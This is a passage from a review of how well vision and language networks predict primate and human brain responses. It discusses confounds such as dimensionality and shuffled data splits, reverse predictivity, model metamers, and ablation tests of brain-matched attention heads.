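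At many sites, ResNet-50's first layer also predicted responses to the object pictures almost as well as its best layer did. Later layers did much better than early ones only on the patterns. A researcher who had only the object pictures could easily have concluded that the first layer encodes much the same features as V4.

The network may still have the right features, with the object pictures being too similar to one another for regression to find the right weights. Ren and Bashivan tested this explanation by refitting the mapping on the patterns. The new mapping predicted new patterns better, but almost none of this improvement carried over to the object pictures. Neither fit found a combination of units that predicts the neuron's responses in general. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because the patterns may be just as limited as the object pictures. Fitting on both kinds of image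 together would be a better test.

Networks trained to resist deliberately misleading pictures often did better on the patterns. Skill at recognising objects in unusual pictures, such as sketches, did not predict how well a network did on the patterns. Bowers and colleagues report a similar drop in human fMRI data, where Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam found no strong RSA match at any network layer for unfamiliar objects.

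### Dimensionality

A network may also score well without any specific confound, simply because its activations vary in many different ways. The usual measure of this is effective dimensionality,

$$D=\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activations along the $i$-th principal component. If a layer varies equally in three directions, $D$ is 3. If one direction has 98% of the variance and the other two have 1% each, $D$ is only 1.04.

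Suppose pictures have 1,000 independent properties, all with the same variance, and a neuron responds to a random mixture of them. With unlimited data, a layer that encodes 100 random mixtures, chosen independently of the neuron, would account for about 10% of the neuron's variance on average. A layer that encodes 500 such mixtures would account for about 50%.

Elmoznino and Bonner (2022), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, found this relationship in real networks. According to Bowers and colleagues, networks with higher effective dimensionality predicted both monkey IT and human visual cortex better, even after controlling for number of units, layer depth and type of training. Bowers and colleagues conclude that a network may top the rankings because of its dimensionality, even if it doesn't process information as the cortex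 does.

More directions also make the mapping harder to fit, however. Canatar and colleagues worked out the trade-off for ridge regression in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*. The share of a neuron's variance that the mapping fails to predict on new pictures is approximately

$$E=\sum_i W_i\,E_i,\qquad E_i=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+p\lambda_i}\right)^2$$

where $W_i$ is the share of the neuron's variance that lies along the model's $i$-th component, and $p$ is the number of pictures used for fitting. The other two quantities depend on the whole set of variances and on the ridge penalty $\alpha$:

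$$\kappa=\alpha+\kappa\sum_j\frac{\lambda_j}{\kappa+p\lambda_j},\qquad \gamma=\sum_j\frac{p\lambda_j^2}{(\kappa+p\lambda_j)^2}$$

The total error is a weighted average of the errors along each component. Regression learns quickly along components where the model varies a lot, so the error is small if the neuron's response lies mostly along those. Where the model doesn't vary at all, $\lambda_i$ is zero and $E_i$ is at least 1, so the mapping can't predict that part of the response however many pictures it is trained on.

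Suppose a layer varies equally in 100 directions and the neuron's response is an exact weighted sum of them, with no noise. Fitting the weights on 50 pictures, with no regularization penalty, then leaves half the variance unpredicted. If the layer had only 20 directions and the response were a weighted sum of those, 50 pictures would be enough for perfect prediction. Extra directions therefore raise the score only if they capture enough of the response to offset the error from estimating more weights.

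Canatar and colleagues applied the theory to many networks and recordings from visual cortex and found that several different geometries gave low error. A network can predict well because a few strong components match the neurons or because many components each match a little, so dimensionality alone can't explain the rankings.

Cortex itself is probably high-dimensional. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in mouse V1 while the mice saw 2,800 natural pictures. The variance of the $n$-th principal component of the responses fell roughly as $1/n$, and there was no point after which the remaining components stopped carrying information about the pictures. If primate IT is similar, a low-dimensional model can't be a good model of it, and correcting the score for dimensionality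 would remove part of a real resemblance. Elmoznino and Bonner treat high dimensionality as an advantage, and in their tests higher-dimensional networks were also better at learning new categories.

Even if the resemblance is real, it is weak evidence of what a model represents, because two layers could both vary in 300 directions and have no feature in common.

### Word position, sentence length and shuffled splits

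Language experiments have additional confounds because the words arrive in order. In one widely used fMRI dataset, people read short passages one sentence at a time. The fMRI signal changes slowly, so responses to neighbouring sentences are similar whatever the sentences mean. If researchers then assign sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, many test sentences will have a neighbour in the fitting set, and a mapping can score well using only information about which passage each sentence came from. Any two slowly drifting quantities can appear related. Bowers and colleagues mention a demonstration that found correlations between activity in mouse brains and cryptocurrency markets.

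*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) measured these effects in three datasets from the 2021 study in which language models predicted nearly all the explainable variance. With randomly shuffled splits, a predictor that encoded only which stimuli had appeared close together in time beat the language models. It also accounted for most of the variance they explained, although it contained no information about language. The researchers kept neighbouring stimuli in the same set for the rest of their analysis.

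They also tested untrained language models, whose surprisingly good scores had suggested that the transformer architecture is itself brain-like. In the passage-reading dataset, these models explained nothing about the brain responses beyond what the length of each sentence and its position in the passage already explained. An untrained transformer can encode both, because models such as GPT-2 add a different pattern of numbers to the activations at each position in the text. The activations at the end of a sentence therefore depend on how many words came before, even without training.

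Training did add to the score. Most of the trained model's score was explained by sentence length, word position and static word embeddings (a fixed list of numbers for each word), with pronouns replaced by the words they stood for. Word senses and sentence structure added a small amount. Word meaning is a plausible feature for a brain and a language model to share, so the score isn't entirely due to confounds. But static embeddings are much older and simpler than transformers, and most of the match required nothing more complex.

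Bowers and colleagues point out two more details in the appendices of the 2021 study. The explainable variance was only 4–10% of the total in three of the four datasets, so "nearly 100%" of it was still a small part of the signal. The models also predicted activity outside the brain's language areas, in some analyses slightly better than inside them. We would expect this second result if simple properties such as sentence length drive part of the score.

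### Features that are useful for almost anything

In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery*, Antonello and Huth dispute that the brain must work by predicting words. They compared many language representations and found that next-word prediction was neither the only nor the best explanation for the representations' brain scores. Within a language model, the representations that best predicted upcoming words were worse at predicting brain activity than some others.

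One proposed explanation is that language models match the brain because their representations capture many different linguistic phenomena. This resembles the argument about dimensionality, except that the variety here is useful information about language. On this account the model and the brain do share features. But a representation that contains many kinds of linguistic information will predict most language areas fairly well, and a high score doesn't show which kinds are responsible.

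Jia applied much stricter controls to three sets of brain recordings from people listening to natural speech. To pass, a model's features had to predict the recordings better than both a baseline of simple confounds and the best of several controls. These controls included random features with the same number of dimensions, random features that drifted at the same rate as the model's, the model's own features shifted in time, and features from text with the words shuffled. None of the 414 comparisons passed, but in 196 of them the model beat the simple baseline and would have passed a test that used only that baseline.

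This result is less damaging than it looks. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation between predicted and recorded responses. Since the models mostly failed to predict these recordings, the study can't show what produces high scores where they do occur. Beating the best of several controls is also a demanding standard, because one of them may do well by luck. Jia showed that the method could detect an artificial signal and, in one dataset, the similarity between repeated recordings. But in another dataset, a comparison between different people's brains failed a related test, so a good model would probably fail it too.

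### Language models that predict monkey vision

Language models can also predict brain responses to pictures when given captions. Some neuroscientists took this as a sign that language shapes the human visual system. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues tested this interpretation in *Monkey See, Model Knew* by running the same analysis on macaques, which don't have language. They used 1,000 captioned photographs and recordings from four people and six macaques (five in IT, one in V1). The models' success at predicting early and late visual areas followed a markedly similar pattern in both species.

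The match therefore doesn't require language. Conwell and colleagues attribute the match to the structure of the visual world, which people's descriptions reflect. A caption that mentions a dog on a beach implies fur, sand and a bright horizon, so a mapping from the words can predict the responses of neurons that respond to any of these.

A language model given only a picture's caption computes nothing from the pixels. It may still share information with IT about which objects are present, but it can't have extracted that information the way a visual system does. If such a model can predict IT responses, a vision model's success at the same task is weak evidence that it contains the visual features IT neurons respond to, unless it does clearly better than the language model on the same pictures.

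### Changing the training and nothing else

One remedy is to compare a trained network with an untrained copy. Both have the same architecture and number of units, and researchers fit the same mapping to both, so any advantage of the trained network must come from training. For vision, Storrs and colleagues found that trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones.

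Models trained on computer code also get positive brain scores, which could mean that brains and models share some abstract structure common to English and code. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained 25 small language models with the same design as GPT-2, five on each of five kinds of text: simple English stories, Python, C functions, and the same functions translated into assembly language and into machine code. Three untrained models provided the baseline. Parra averaged the correlation with brain responses over all twelve layers to avoid choosing a layer that scored well by chance.

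| Recordings | Untrained | Code (average) | English stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading passages | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| fMRI, reading single sentences | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| fMRI, listening to stories | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Electrodes on the brain, reading word by word | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

In the first two datasets, the English models clearly beat the code models, which did about as well as untrained models. The code models' positive scores therefore came mostly from things an untrained network already has. Even for the English models, most of the correlation with responses to single sentences was there before training. In the other two datasets, the English models had no reliable advantage over the code models. The word-by-word recordings may be especially easy to predict from a word's position, since brain activity in that experiment tends to build up over a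 sentence.

The results also suggest that dimensionality doesn't fully explain the scores. On the reading passages, the untrained models had an effective dimensionality of roughly 60 to 80 and the models trained on machine code had about 3, yet their scores were almost the same (0.064 and 0.060). The English models had about 26 and scored twice as high. They also did better on these passages under RSA, which involves no fitting, with a peak correlation of 0.14 compared with 0.07 or less for the machine-code models. On a second set of passages from the same study, however, the machine-code models had the highest RSA result, which is hard to explain by anything they could have learned about English.

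The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the models went through the Python text almost seven times but saw only about a third of the assembly text. With only three untrained models, the advantage of English-trained models over untrained ones also wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, although every English-trained model scored higher than every untrained one in the first two datasets.

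Controlled training shows that learning English raises the score, but not which part of what the models learned is responsible. Bowers and colleagues make a similar criticism of vision studies, where even comparing a carefully matched pair of networks doesn't show which properties of the pictures drive the predictions. Parra therefore trained new models on altered versions of the stories. Replacing each content word with its own invented word throughout didn't lower the score on the reading passages (0.115, compared with 0.107 for the original stories). Shuffling the word order didn't cause a detectable drop, and neither did swapping words with others of the same part of speech, though with only three models for each version, the tests could have missed small effects. Still, a model trained on scrambled sentences has had little chance to learn English grammar, so grammar probably contributes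 little to its score on these passages.

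## How much of a model's representation has a counterpart in the brain?

A model can have a high neural predictivity score even if much of its representation has no counterpart in the brain, because the score only measures how much of the brain's response the model accounts for. Suppose a layer encodes 100 independent properties of a picture, all with the same variance, and the recorded neurons respond to different mixtures of just 40 of them. With enough pictures and no noise, a linear mapping from the layer predicts every neuron perfectly. Predicting the layer from the neurons, however, recovers only 40% of the layer's variance, because the neurons carry no information about the other 60 properties.

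A layer with 400 properties, including the same 40, would also predict the neurons perfectly, but the neurons would account for only 10% of the layer's properties. A neuroscientist might see the other 360 as clutter in an otherwise good model of the brain, but they are most of what someone studying the network's representations has to explain.

### Predicting the model from the brain

Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, ran the mapping in both directions, in a study that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in March 2026. They call the usual score forward predictivity and the new one reverse predictivity. For unit $i$ and picture $x$, the reverse prediction is

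$$\hat a_i(x)=c_i+\sum_{s=1}^{N} v_{i,s}\,r_s(x)$$

where $r_s(x)$ is the response of recording site $s$, $N$ is the number of sites, and the fitting has to find the weights $v_{i,s}$ and the constant $c_i$. Each unit gets its own score, the share of its variance that the recordings predict.

The conference abstracts in the Vision Sciences Society's *Theory* (2025) include an early account of the experiment. Muzellec and Kar recorded from 288 IT sites in two macaques, using 1,320 pictures and 45 tasks of telling two kinds of object apart. York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) lists ten kinds of object, including bears, faces, chairs and planes, which make exactly 45 pairs. The researchers also used 300 pictures of the same objects in other styles, such as outlines and drawings.

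Models that explained about 50% of the variance in inferior temporal (IT) cortex often contained units that the neural recordings could not predict. When Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's recording sites from the other's, the results were similar in both directions. They conclude that the asymmetry between models and brains reflects a real mismatch in what the two represent.

*Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) reports that recordings from 168 IT sites, using 3,200 pictures, explained on average 12% of the variance of a unit in one layer of a ResNet-50. The network was trained without labels using SimCLR, a method that trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs. The 12% figure may be lower than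 for most networks, because Kostousov et al. chose this type of training for its especially large asymmetry.

### Common and unique units

Muzellec and Kar call units with a match in IT "common" and those without one "unique". The 2025 conference abstract compares the top and bottom tenth of units, while Kostousov and colleagues use the top and bottom fifth. With cut-offs like these, every layer has units of both kinds, and so would an exact copy of IT. The labels rank units within a layer but don't show how many lack a counterpart.

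The split also depends on how the layer distributes its features over units. In the example with 100 properties, if each unit encodes one property, the neurons predict 40 units perfectly and the other 60 not at all. If we rotate the layer so that every unit mixes all 100 properties equally, the neurons predict 40% of each unit's variance. The average is the same in both cases, but no unit in the rotated layer is clearly common or unique. A researcher who thinks of features as directions would need to look for the directions that the neurons predict well or badly, which may not line up with units.

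Common units also predicted behaviour better. The researchers collected object-discrimination data from 80 people and the monkeys, and the top tenth of units predicted the performance of both species better than the bottom tenth. IT neurons that were easier to predict from another monkey's IT also predicted human behaviour better. Muzellec and Kar suggest that this may reflect mechanisms shared across species.

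A less interesting possible explanation is that units that respond strongly and consistently to the object in a picture are both easier to predict from IT and more useful for predicting errors in an object task. A unit that encodes the background would be hard to predict from IT and of little use for predicting those errors, even if the brain encodes backgrounds outside IT.

### Could the electrodes have missed the rest?

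A few hundred recording sites are a tiny sample of IT, so a model unit might have a counterpart that the electrodes missed. Muzellec and Kar's comparison between monkeys only partly addresses this objection.

Suppose a model is a perfect copy of IT, and both encode 1,000 independent properties with equal variance. We record from 100 sites in each of two monkeys, without noise, and each site responds to its own random mixture of the 1,000 properties. On average, the results would be:

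| Prediction | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Monkey 1's sites from the model | 100% |
| The model's units from monkey 1's sites | 10% |
| Monkey 2's sites from monkey 1's sites | 10% |
| Monkey 1's sites from monkey 2's sites | 10% |

Suppose a model matched the brain perfectly. Predictions between two monkeys' recordings would be equally accurate in both directions, but predictions between the model and a monkey would not, because we record all of the model and only a small part of each brain. The symmetry between monkeys, whose samples are similarly small, therefore doesn't answer the objection that unequal sampling causes the model's asymmetry.

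It is useful to compare how well the same electrodes predict a model's units and another monkey's neurons. In the table, monkey 1's sites predict the model's units exactly as well as they predict monkey 2's sites. If real recordings predict another monkey's neurons much better than they predict a model's units, a shortage of electrodes can't fully explain the difference, unless the model's variance is spread over many more dimensions than IT's.

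Real IT is probably easier to sample than this example suggests, because some dimensions of its activity vary far more than others. If the variance of the $n$-th component fell as $1/n$, as in the mouse recordings described earlier, the largest 100 of 1,000 components would hold 69% of the variance, so 100 sites could capture much more than 10%. The same electrodes also predict some units in a layer well and others in that layer badly, whereas in the example they would predict all of them about equally badly. However, a unit that encodes only low-variance components of IT's activity would also be hard to predict from a small sample.

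Researchers could measure the effect of sampling by replacing the monkey with a second copy of the network, trained from a different random start. They would take 288 of its units, add noise like that in the recordings, and use them to predict the first copy. The result would show what reverse predictivity to expect from 288 sites when the two systems have the same design and training.

More electrodes wouldn't bring the figure to 100%, because monkeys also differ from one another. Kar and DiCarlo (2025), in *Inter-individual Variability in Primate Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*, compared eight macaques that saw the same 640 pictures. Linear regression explained about 60% of the variance between individuals, even after they extrapolated to correct for limited sampling. One-to-one matching found some nearly identical responses in different animals, but not a complete match. About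 40% of the variance in one monkey's IT may have no linear counterpart in another's. A model unit that a monkey's recordings can't predict might be no more unusual than some neurons in another monkey. This supports the proposal in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* to use similarity between brains as the standard.

The 60% isn't directly comparable to the 12% for the SimCLR network, because only the 60% is corrected for sampling, and the animals, pictures and methods differ. Future experiments could test how much of a model's layer the brain predicts after the same correction.

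### Units that look unmatched because of the mapping

Some units may have counterparts that a weighted sum can't recover. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* demonstrates this with a simulated population of AlexNets that had the same design but different random starting weights and a different order of training pictures. Each unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs, then passes the result through an activation function, in this case softplus, a smooth function that flattens strongly negative values to nearly zero.

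Before the activation function, the two networks' values at the same layer were close to linearly related. After the activation function, linear regression predicted one network's middle layers from the other's only moderately well, but the weighted sums in the next layer were close to linearly related again. Someone who looked only at the middle layers' final activations could have concluded that the networks had learned quite different features.

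The fix was to undo the activation function in one network, fit a linear mapping to the other, and then reapply the function. This mapping was much stricter than a seven-layer network fitted to a million activation patterns, but it predicted the second network about as well. It also made different layers easier to tell apart. Neurons have a similar threshold, since they can't fire at a negative rate, so some of a model's apparently unique units may become predictable with a mapping that allows for it. The correction might also improve predictions between monkeys, so it wouldn't necessarily close the gap.

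The match could also depend on what the animals were doing. Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, recorded from two monkeys as they passively viewed 1,320 pictures and as they discriminated between the objects in them, then compared both sets of recordings with 38 networks. Overall, the recordings made during the task predicted the networks no better than those made during passive viewing. They should have predicted them better if the unmatched units corresponded to activity that appears only during a task. According to the abstract, reverse predictivity was significantly higher for passive viewing, but the statistic given there shows no reliable difference (p = 0.577).

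Activity during the task did predict behaviour better, so IT has something task-related that the networks lack. But this doesn't help to find counterparts in the brain for the networks' extra units.

### Why reverse predictivity can rise without new shared features

A change to a model can move forward and reverse predictivity in opposite directions. As described earlier, Elmoznino and Bonner found that networks with higher effective dimensionality predicted visual cortex better. Extra dimensions can raise forward predictivity if any of them match the neurons, but each one that the neurons lack lowers reverse predictivity. In *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, a talk abstract, Muzellec reports that increasing a model's capacity and optimising it for a single task both raised forward predictivity and lowered reverse predictivity.

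Kostousov and colleagues tested the role of dimensionality by changing how one type of network trained. They assumed that the variance of a layer's $n$-th component falls roughly as

$$\lambda_n\propto n^{-\alpha}$$

A larger $\alpha$ means the variance falls faster, so fewer components hold most of it. A penalty added to SimCLR's training, which used no brain data, pushed $\alpha$ in one late layer towards a chosen target.

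As $\alpha$ rose, effective dimensionality fell and reverse predictivity increased, from 12% in the ordinary network to 29% in the networks with the largest $\alpha$. In those networks, the recordings explained 45% of the variance of the top fifth of units. The researchers combined the forward score $F$ and the reverse score $R$ into one number,

$$B=\frac{2FR}{F+R}$$

which is low if either score is low. It rose from about 20% to 31%. They describe the accompanying loss of forward predictivity as modest, but if this number comes from the same averages, forward predictivity must have fallen from over 40% to about 33%.

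This is good evidence that reverse predictivity depends on how a layer distributes its variance, but not that the reshaped networks gained brain-like features. In the earlier example of the rotated layer, every unit mixes 100 properties and the neurons respond to 40 of them. If training shrinks the variance of the other 60 to a tenth of what it was, the neurons account for $40/(40+6)$, or 87%, of each unit's variance instead of 40%. The layer still encodes all 100 properties, and later layers could amplify the weakened ones. The networks in the experiment may have changed in a more interesting way, but the score alone can't show whether they did.

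The penalty also affected predictivity in ways that $\alpha$ does not explain. Penalized networks with about the same $\alpha$ as the ordinary network had lower reverse predictivity, and stronger penalties were associated with lower forward predictivity regardless of the resulting $\alpha$.

Models with fewer dimensions can sometimes predict the brain better. The Vision Sciences Society abstracts also describe TopoNets, networks trained so that their units form maps like those of related neurons on the surface of the cortex. This training lowered the networks' dimensionality and improved their predictions of neural data. The effect of removing dimensions presumably depends on which ones are removed.

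Training on a broader task may improve the match in both directions, from model to brain and from brain to model. Kar and his colleagues trained networks to predict how well people would remember a picture. According to their abstract, republished by Blackrock Neurotech, these networks had fewer units with no counterpart in IT and explained variance in IT that recognition-trained networks missed. Some of IT's activity may look unrelated to a recognition network because IT does more than recognise objects.

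Muzellec and Kar also found that reverse predictivity depended on adversarial robustness, which is how well a network resists small changes made to a picture to mislead it. Experiments that used specially designed pictures to drive IT neurons suggest why this might matter. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 gave much better control of the neurons than an ordinary one, although the two predicted responses to natural pictures about equally well. An ordinary network may respond to fine patterns that have little effect on the neurons, and adversarial training discourages it from relying on them.

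### Pictures that look the same to a network but not to people

Researchers use reverse predictivity to look for properties that a model encodes and the brain doesn't. A model can also discard properties that the brain keeps, and researchers look for these with model metamers. In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look identical to a person. A model metamer is a picture or sound that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural one does.

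To make one, researchers run a photograph of, say, a dog through the network and record the activations in one layer. They then adjust the pixels of a random-noise image until it produces the same activations in that layer. Every later layer receives the same input as it did for the photograph, so the network also classifies the new image as a dog.

People often can't recognise model metamers. Those made from a network's late layers are the hardest to recognise and can look like noise or meaningless texture, even though these layers supposedly correspond to IT. Adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise but doesn't remove the difference between networks and people.

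A network with this problem can still have a high neural predictivity score. The fur unit in the earlier example predicts the cat-shape neuron well on ordinary photographs, even though a fur coat could be a metamer of a cat for that unit. If someone can tell the metamer from the original, at least some of their neurons must respond differently to the two pictures. A layer with identical activations for both can't predict that difference through any mapping. This failure doesn't lower the benchmark score because the test pictures don't include metamers.

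Metamers are therefore useful for checking whether a description of a brain area also applies to a model layer that predicts its responses. Suppose a late layer predicts IT well, and a researcher concludes that it represents object shape the way IT does. If the layer's metamers have no visible shape, the conclusion is wrong, and showing this requires no further neural recordings.

People also differ in their metamers, which *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* mentions as a reason why even two brains may not predict each other perfectly. But we wouldn't expect these differences to be so large that one person sees a clear dog where another sees noise.

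### How much of a large network does a neuron need?

Work on V4 suggests that predicting a neuron may need only a small part of a large network. Researchers trained a large network on recordings from macaque V4, then compressed it into small networks that each predicted a single neuron. The small networks remained accurate with far fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

The compact models were also small enough for the researchers to study how they worked. Models of different neurons began with similar filters but combined the filters' outputs differently, and this combining step determined what each neuron responded to most strongly. By examining a model that detected dots, the researchers found a set of simple operations that a dot-selective V4 neuron might carry out.

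For interpretability, this is a more direct use of brain data than scoring an existing network, because the compact model shows how the response could arise. But it explains only the neuron, and a network trained to recognise objects may detect dots in another way. The small size of the compact models also doesn't mean that the rest of a large network has no counterpart in the brain. A model of one neuron may need few parameters while models of the thousands of neurons around it need different ones, and the number of parameters in a model isn't the number of features it represents.

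Researchers can also ask which parts of the *brain's* activity a model recovers. A target-space recovery profile, an idea from 2026, divides a brain region's responses into dimensions and scores the model on each one separately. Here is an example with invented numbers, for a region with three dimensions:

| Dimension | Share of the region's variance | Recovered by model P | Recovered by model Q |
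|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Total | 100% | 60% | 60% |

An ordinary benchmark would give both models 60%. The profile shows that a linear mapping can't recover any of the third dimension from model P, but can recover part of every dimension from model Q. In recent fMRI datasets, several people viewed the same pictures repeatedly, so researchers can also calculate how well they can recover each dimension of one person's brain responses from another's. If they can easily recover dimension 3 from a second brain but can't recover it from model P, the model is missing something. If they can't recover it from the second brain either, the dimension may be noise or peculiar to one person.

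A recovery profile is still a forward comparison, so it wouldn't show that model P also had 300 dimensions of its own. Researchers would need to report reverse predictivity as well to describe the overlap in both directions.

### Interpreting a unit with no match

If a unit's reverse predictivity is near zero, we can safely conclude that no weighted sum of the recorded sites predicts that unit on the pictures used. If the same sites predict another monkey's neurons well, we can also conclude that the unit is less like the recorded neurons than the other monkey's neurons are.

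In York University's announcement, Kar goes further and suggests that current vision models rely in part on "internal strategies that the brain may not use". That may be right, but a unit could also encode something that the brain represents outside IT. It might also play no part in solving the task, if it is left over from the network's random starting weights and later layers don't use it.

The choice of pictures limits the conclusion too. The main set has ten kinds of object, so the response of a unit that detects printed text might hardly vary across it, leaving almost nothing to predict. The same unit could show a clear counterpart if the monkeys saw pictures of letters.

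Even a unit with an obvious label may have no direct counterpart in the brain. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity in artificial networks* (2026) compared units that respond most to one category, such as faces, with the human brain regions that prefer faces, bodies and places. The units lacked the stable pattern of responses found in those regions. A mapping could predict the regions' responses without these units, and these units alone were not enough to predict them. So a network can predict the brain's face area well without its "face units" being the reason, and it would be a mistake to assume that what neuroscientists know about the area also applies to those units.

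Reverse predictivity is most useful to interpretability researchers as a rough limit on how much of a layer brain data can help explain. For the SimCLR network, the recordings accounted for 12% of the variance of an average unit, so knowing exactly what every recorded site responds to would still leave most of the layer unexplained. Better sampling or a better mapping could raise that figure. The true overlap in features could also be smaller than the figure suggests, because confounds work in both directions. For example, neurons that respond to cat shapes can predict a unit that responds to fur, and vice versa.

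For the remaining units, researchers have to use methods that don't depend on the brain, such as finding the pictures that activate a unit most or checking whether its feature recurs in other networks. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* does the latter for 162 networks. A feature that appears in many networks but not in the brain recordings would be especially worth studying, because it is unlikely to be an accident of one network's training.

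## Are the parts of a model that match the brain the parts it computes with?

Muzellec and Kar found that network units with a match in IT predicted behaviour better than units without one, but this doesn't show whether the network relies on the matched units.

Model C in the section on scoring has a face unit $a_1$, a chair unit $a_2$ and a watermark unit $a_3$, and the recorded neuron fires at a rate of $2a_1$. Suppose the model's output is $5a_3$. Setting $a_1$ to zero lowers the correlation with the neuron from 1 to 0 but doesn't change the output. If $a_3$ is set to zero instead, the output is always 0 and the correlation stays at 1.

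Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that real systems also contain information they don't use. Researchers can decode a picture's category from activity in much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the picture. Language models encode grammatical properties even when their training task doesn't need them, and a probe's accuracy in decoding a property is not a reliable measure of how much the model's behaviour depends on it.

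### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers usually ablate a part of a model by setting its activations to zero. Activation patching tries to restore an ability instead of removing one. Researchers run the model on a normal input and save the activations of one part. They then run it on a corrupted input, from which they have removed the information needed for the answer, and insert the saved activations. The effect of part $h$ is

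$$E_h=P(\text{answer}\mid\text{corrupted input, } h \text{ restored})-P(\text{answer}\mid\text{corrupted input})$$

If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.05 on the corrupted input and 0.20 after the patch, the effect is 0.15.

Ablation can miss a part that the model uses. If two units carry the same information and the next layer takes the larger of the two, removing only one has no effect. Hu and colleagues describe a similar experiment on an area of the mouse brain that plans movements. When experimenters briefly silenced the area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both hemispheres, it didn't recover before the mouse had to move. Similarly, later layers in a language model can partly compensate for a missing component.

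Ablation can also exaggerate a part's importance. Suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch immediately disrupts its singing by disturbing other circuits, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover. In a network, a unit whose value always stays between 4.9 and 5.1 carries very little information, yet setting it to zero moves it by 25 times its normal range and may disrupt everything downstream. Replacing the value with its average would avoid this large shift.

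Patching results, however, can depend on how researchers corrupt the input, and neither method shows what a part does. To find that out, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that the part supposedly performs and predicting which later quantities should change, and which shouldn't, when researchers disturb the part.

### Removing the most brain-like attention heads

The most direct test so far is Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues' (2026) *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* They ranked parts of language models by how closely they matched brain activity recorded during a task, then removed those parts and measured the models' performance on a text version of the same task.

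The task was to complete an abstract pattern. People saw seven icons in an arrangement such as AAABAAA and chose the eighth, here B, from four options. The models received words instead of icons, so the same pattern might be "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", with "risk" as the answer. The task used eight patterns, and each prompt began with three solved examples.

The parts were attention heads. Each layer of a transformer has many heads, and each head assigns weights to the words so far and uses them to combine information from those words. The researchers first studied Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads, then extended the tests to 16 other models. The 17 models have between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters.

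The brain data were EEG recordings from an earlier study that recruited 25 adults. Each time a person's gaze landed on an icon in the sequence, the researchers took the next 600 milliseconds of EEG. They averaged these segments over 17 electrodes at the front of the head and over participants to get one waveform per pattern. They then used the correlations between waveforms to make an 8 by 8 table of how much the brain's responses differed between patterns.

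Pinier and colleagues scored every head in three ways:

- The *brain score* is the RSA match between the head's own table of differences and the EEG table.
- The *patching score* measures how much the head helps to restore the right answer. The researchers replaced symbols at random so that the pattern disappeared, then inserted the head's average output from intact prompts. Interpretability researchers call the heads with the largest effects function-vector heads.
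- The *concept score* is high if the head's output depends on the pattern and stays similar when the symbols change from English words to German words or punctuation, or when the question changes from multiple choice to open-ended.

A head's brain score was almost unrelated to its patching score. The rank correlation between the two across heads averaged 0.017 over the 17 models and never exceeded 0.077. The correlation between brain scores and concept scores averaged 0.10 but ranged from −0.20 to 0.33. It was positive in every Llama model and negative in every instruction-tuned Qwen model.

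A rank correlation over thousands of heads can miss a relationship among the few that matter, so the ablation results are more informative. The researchers removed heads from highest to lowest on each score and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random heads. The table gives the largest average difference over the 17 models. The last two rows are for heads ranked by where they attend.

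| Heads removed first | Peak accuracy loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Function-vector (highest patching score) | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain-matched | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Repetition (attend to repeated symbols) | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Novelty (attend to the odd one out) | 0.3 points at most | – |

In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 125 function-vector heads lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Removing brain-matched heads in that model lowered accuracy about as much as removing random ones. But in 15 of the 17 models, removing brain-matched heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, averaged over the first 30% of heads removed. Brain-matched heads therefore contribute to the task, but how well a head matches the brain is a poor guide to how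 much it matters.

The gap between 42.6 and 12.8 makes the brain score look worse than it is, because the researchers selected the function-vector heads for their effect on this task. Disabling those heads was almost bound to do the most damage. Concept heads are a fairer comparison because the concept score, like the brain score, depends only on what a head encodes. Disabling them still did more damage than disabling the brain-matched heads.

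### How much can one EEG table show?

The brain score is also very noisy. An 8 by 8 table of differences contains only 28 distinct values, and these aren't independent because each pattern appears in seven of them. With thousands of heads to compare, some will match 28 numbers well by luck. This noise pulls the correlation with patching scores towards zero and makes the top of the brain ranking more like a random sample. A less noisy brain score might therefore pick out more important heads. Calculating the scores separately from two halves of the participants would show whether the same heads rank highest in both.

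Other problems could have made the brain-matched heads look more important than they are. The random heads were equal in number to the brain-matched heads but weren't drawn from the same layers. If brain-matched heads are more common in layers where removing any head is harmful, part of the 12.8 points is due to their layer rather than their match to the brain.

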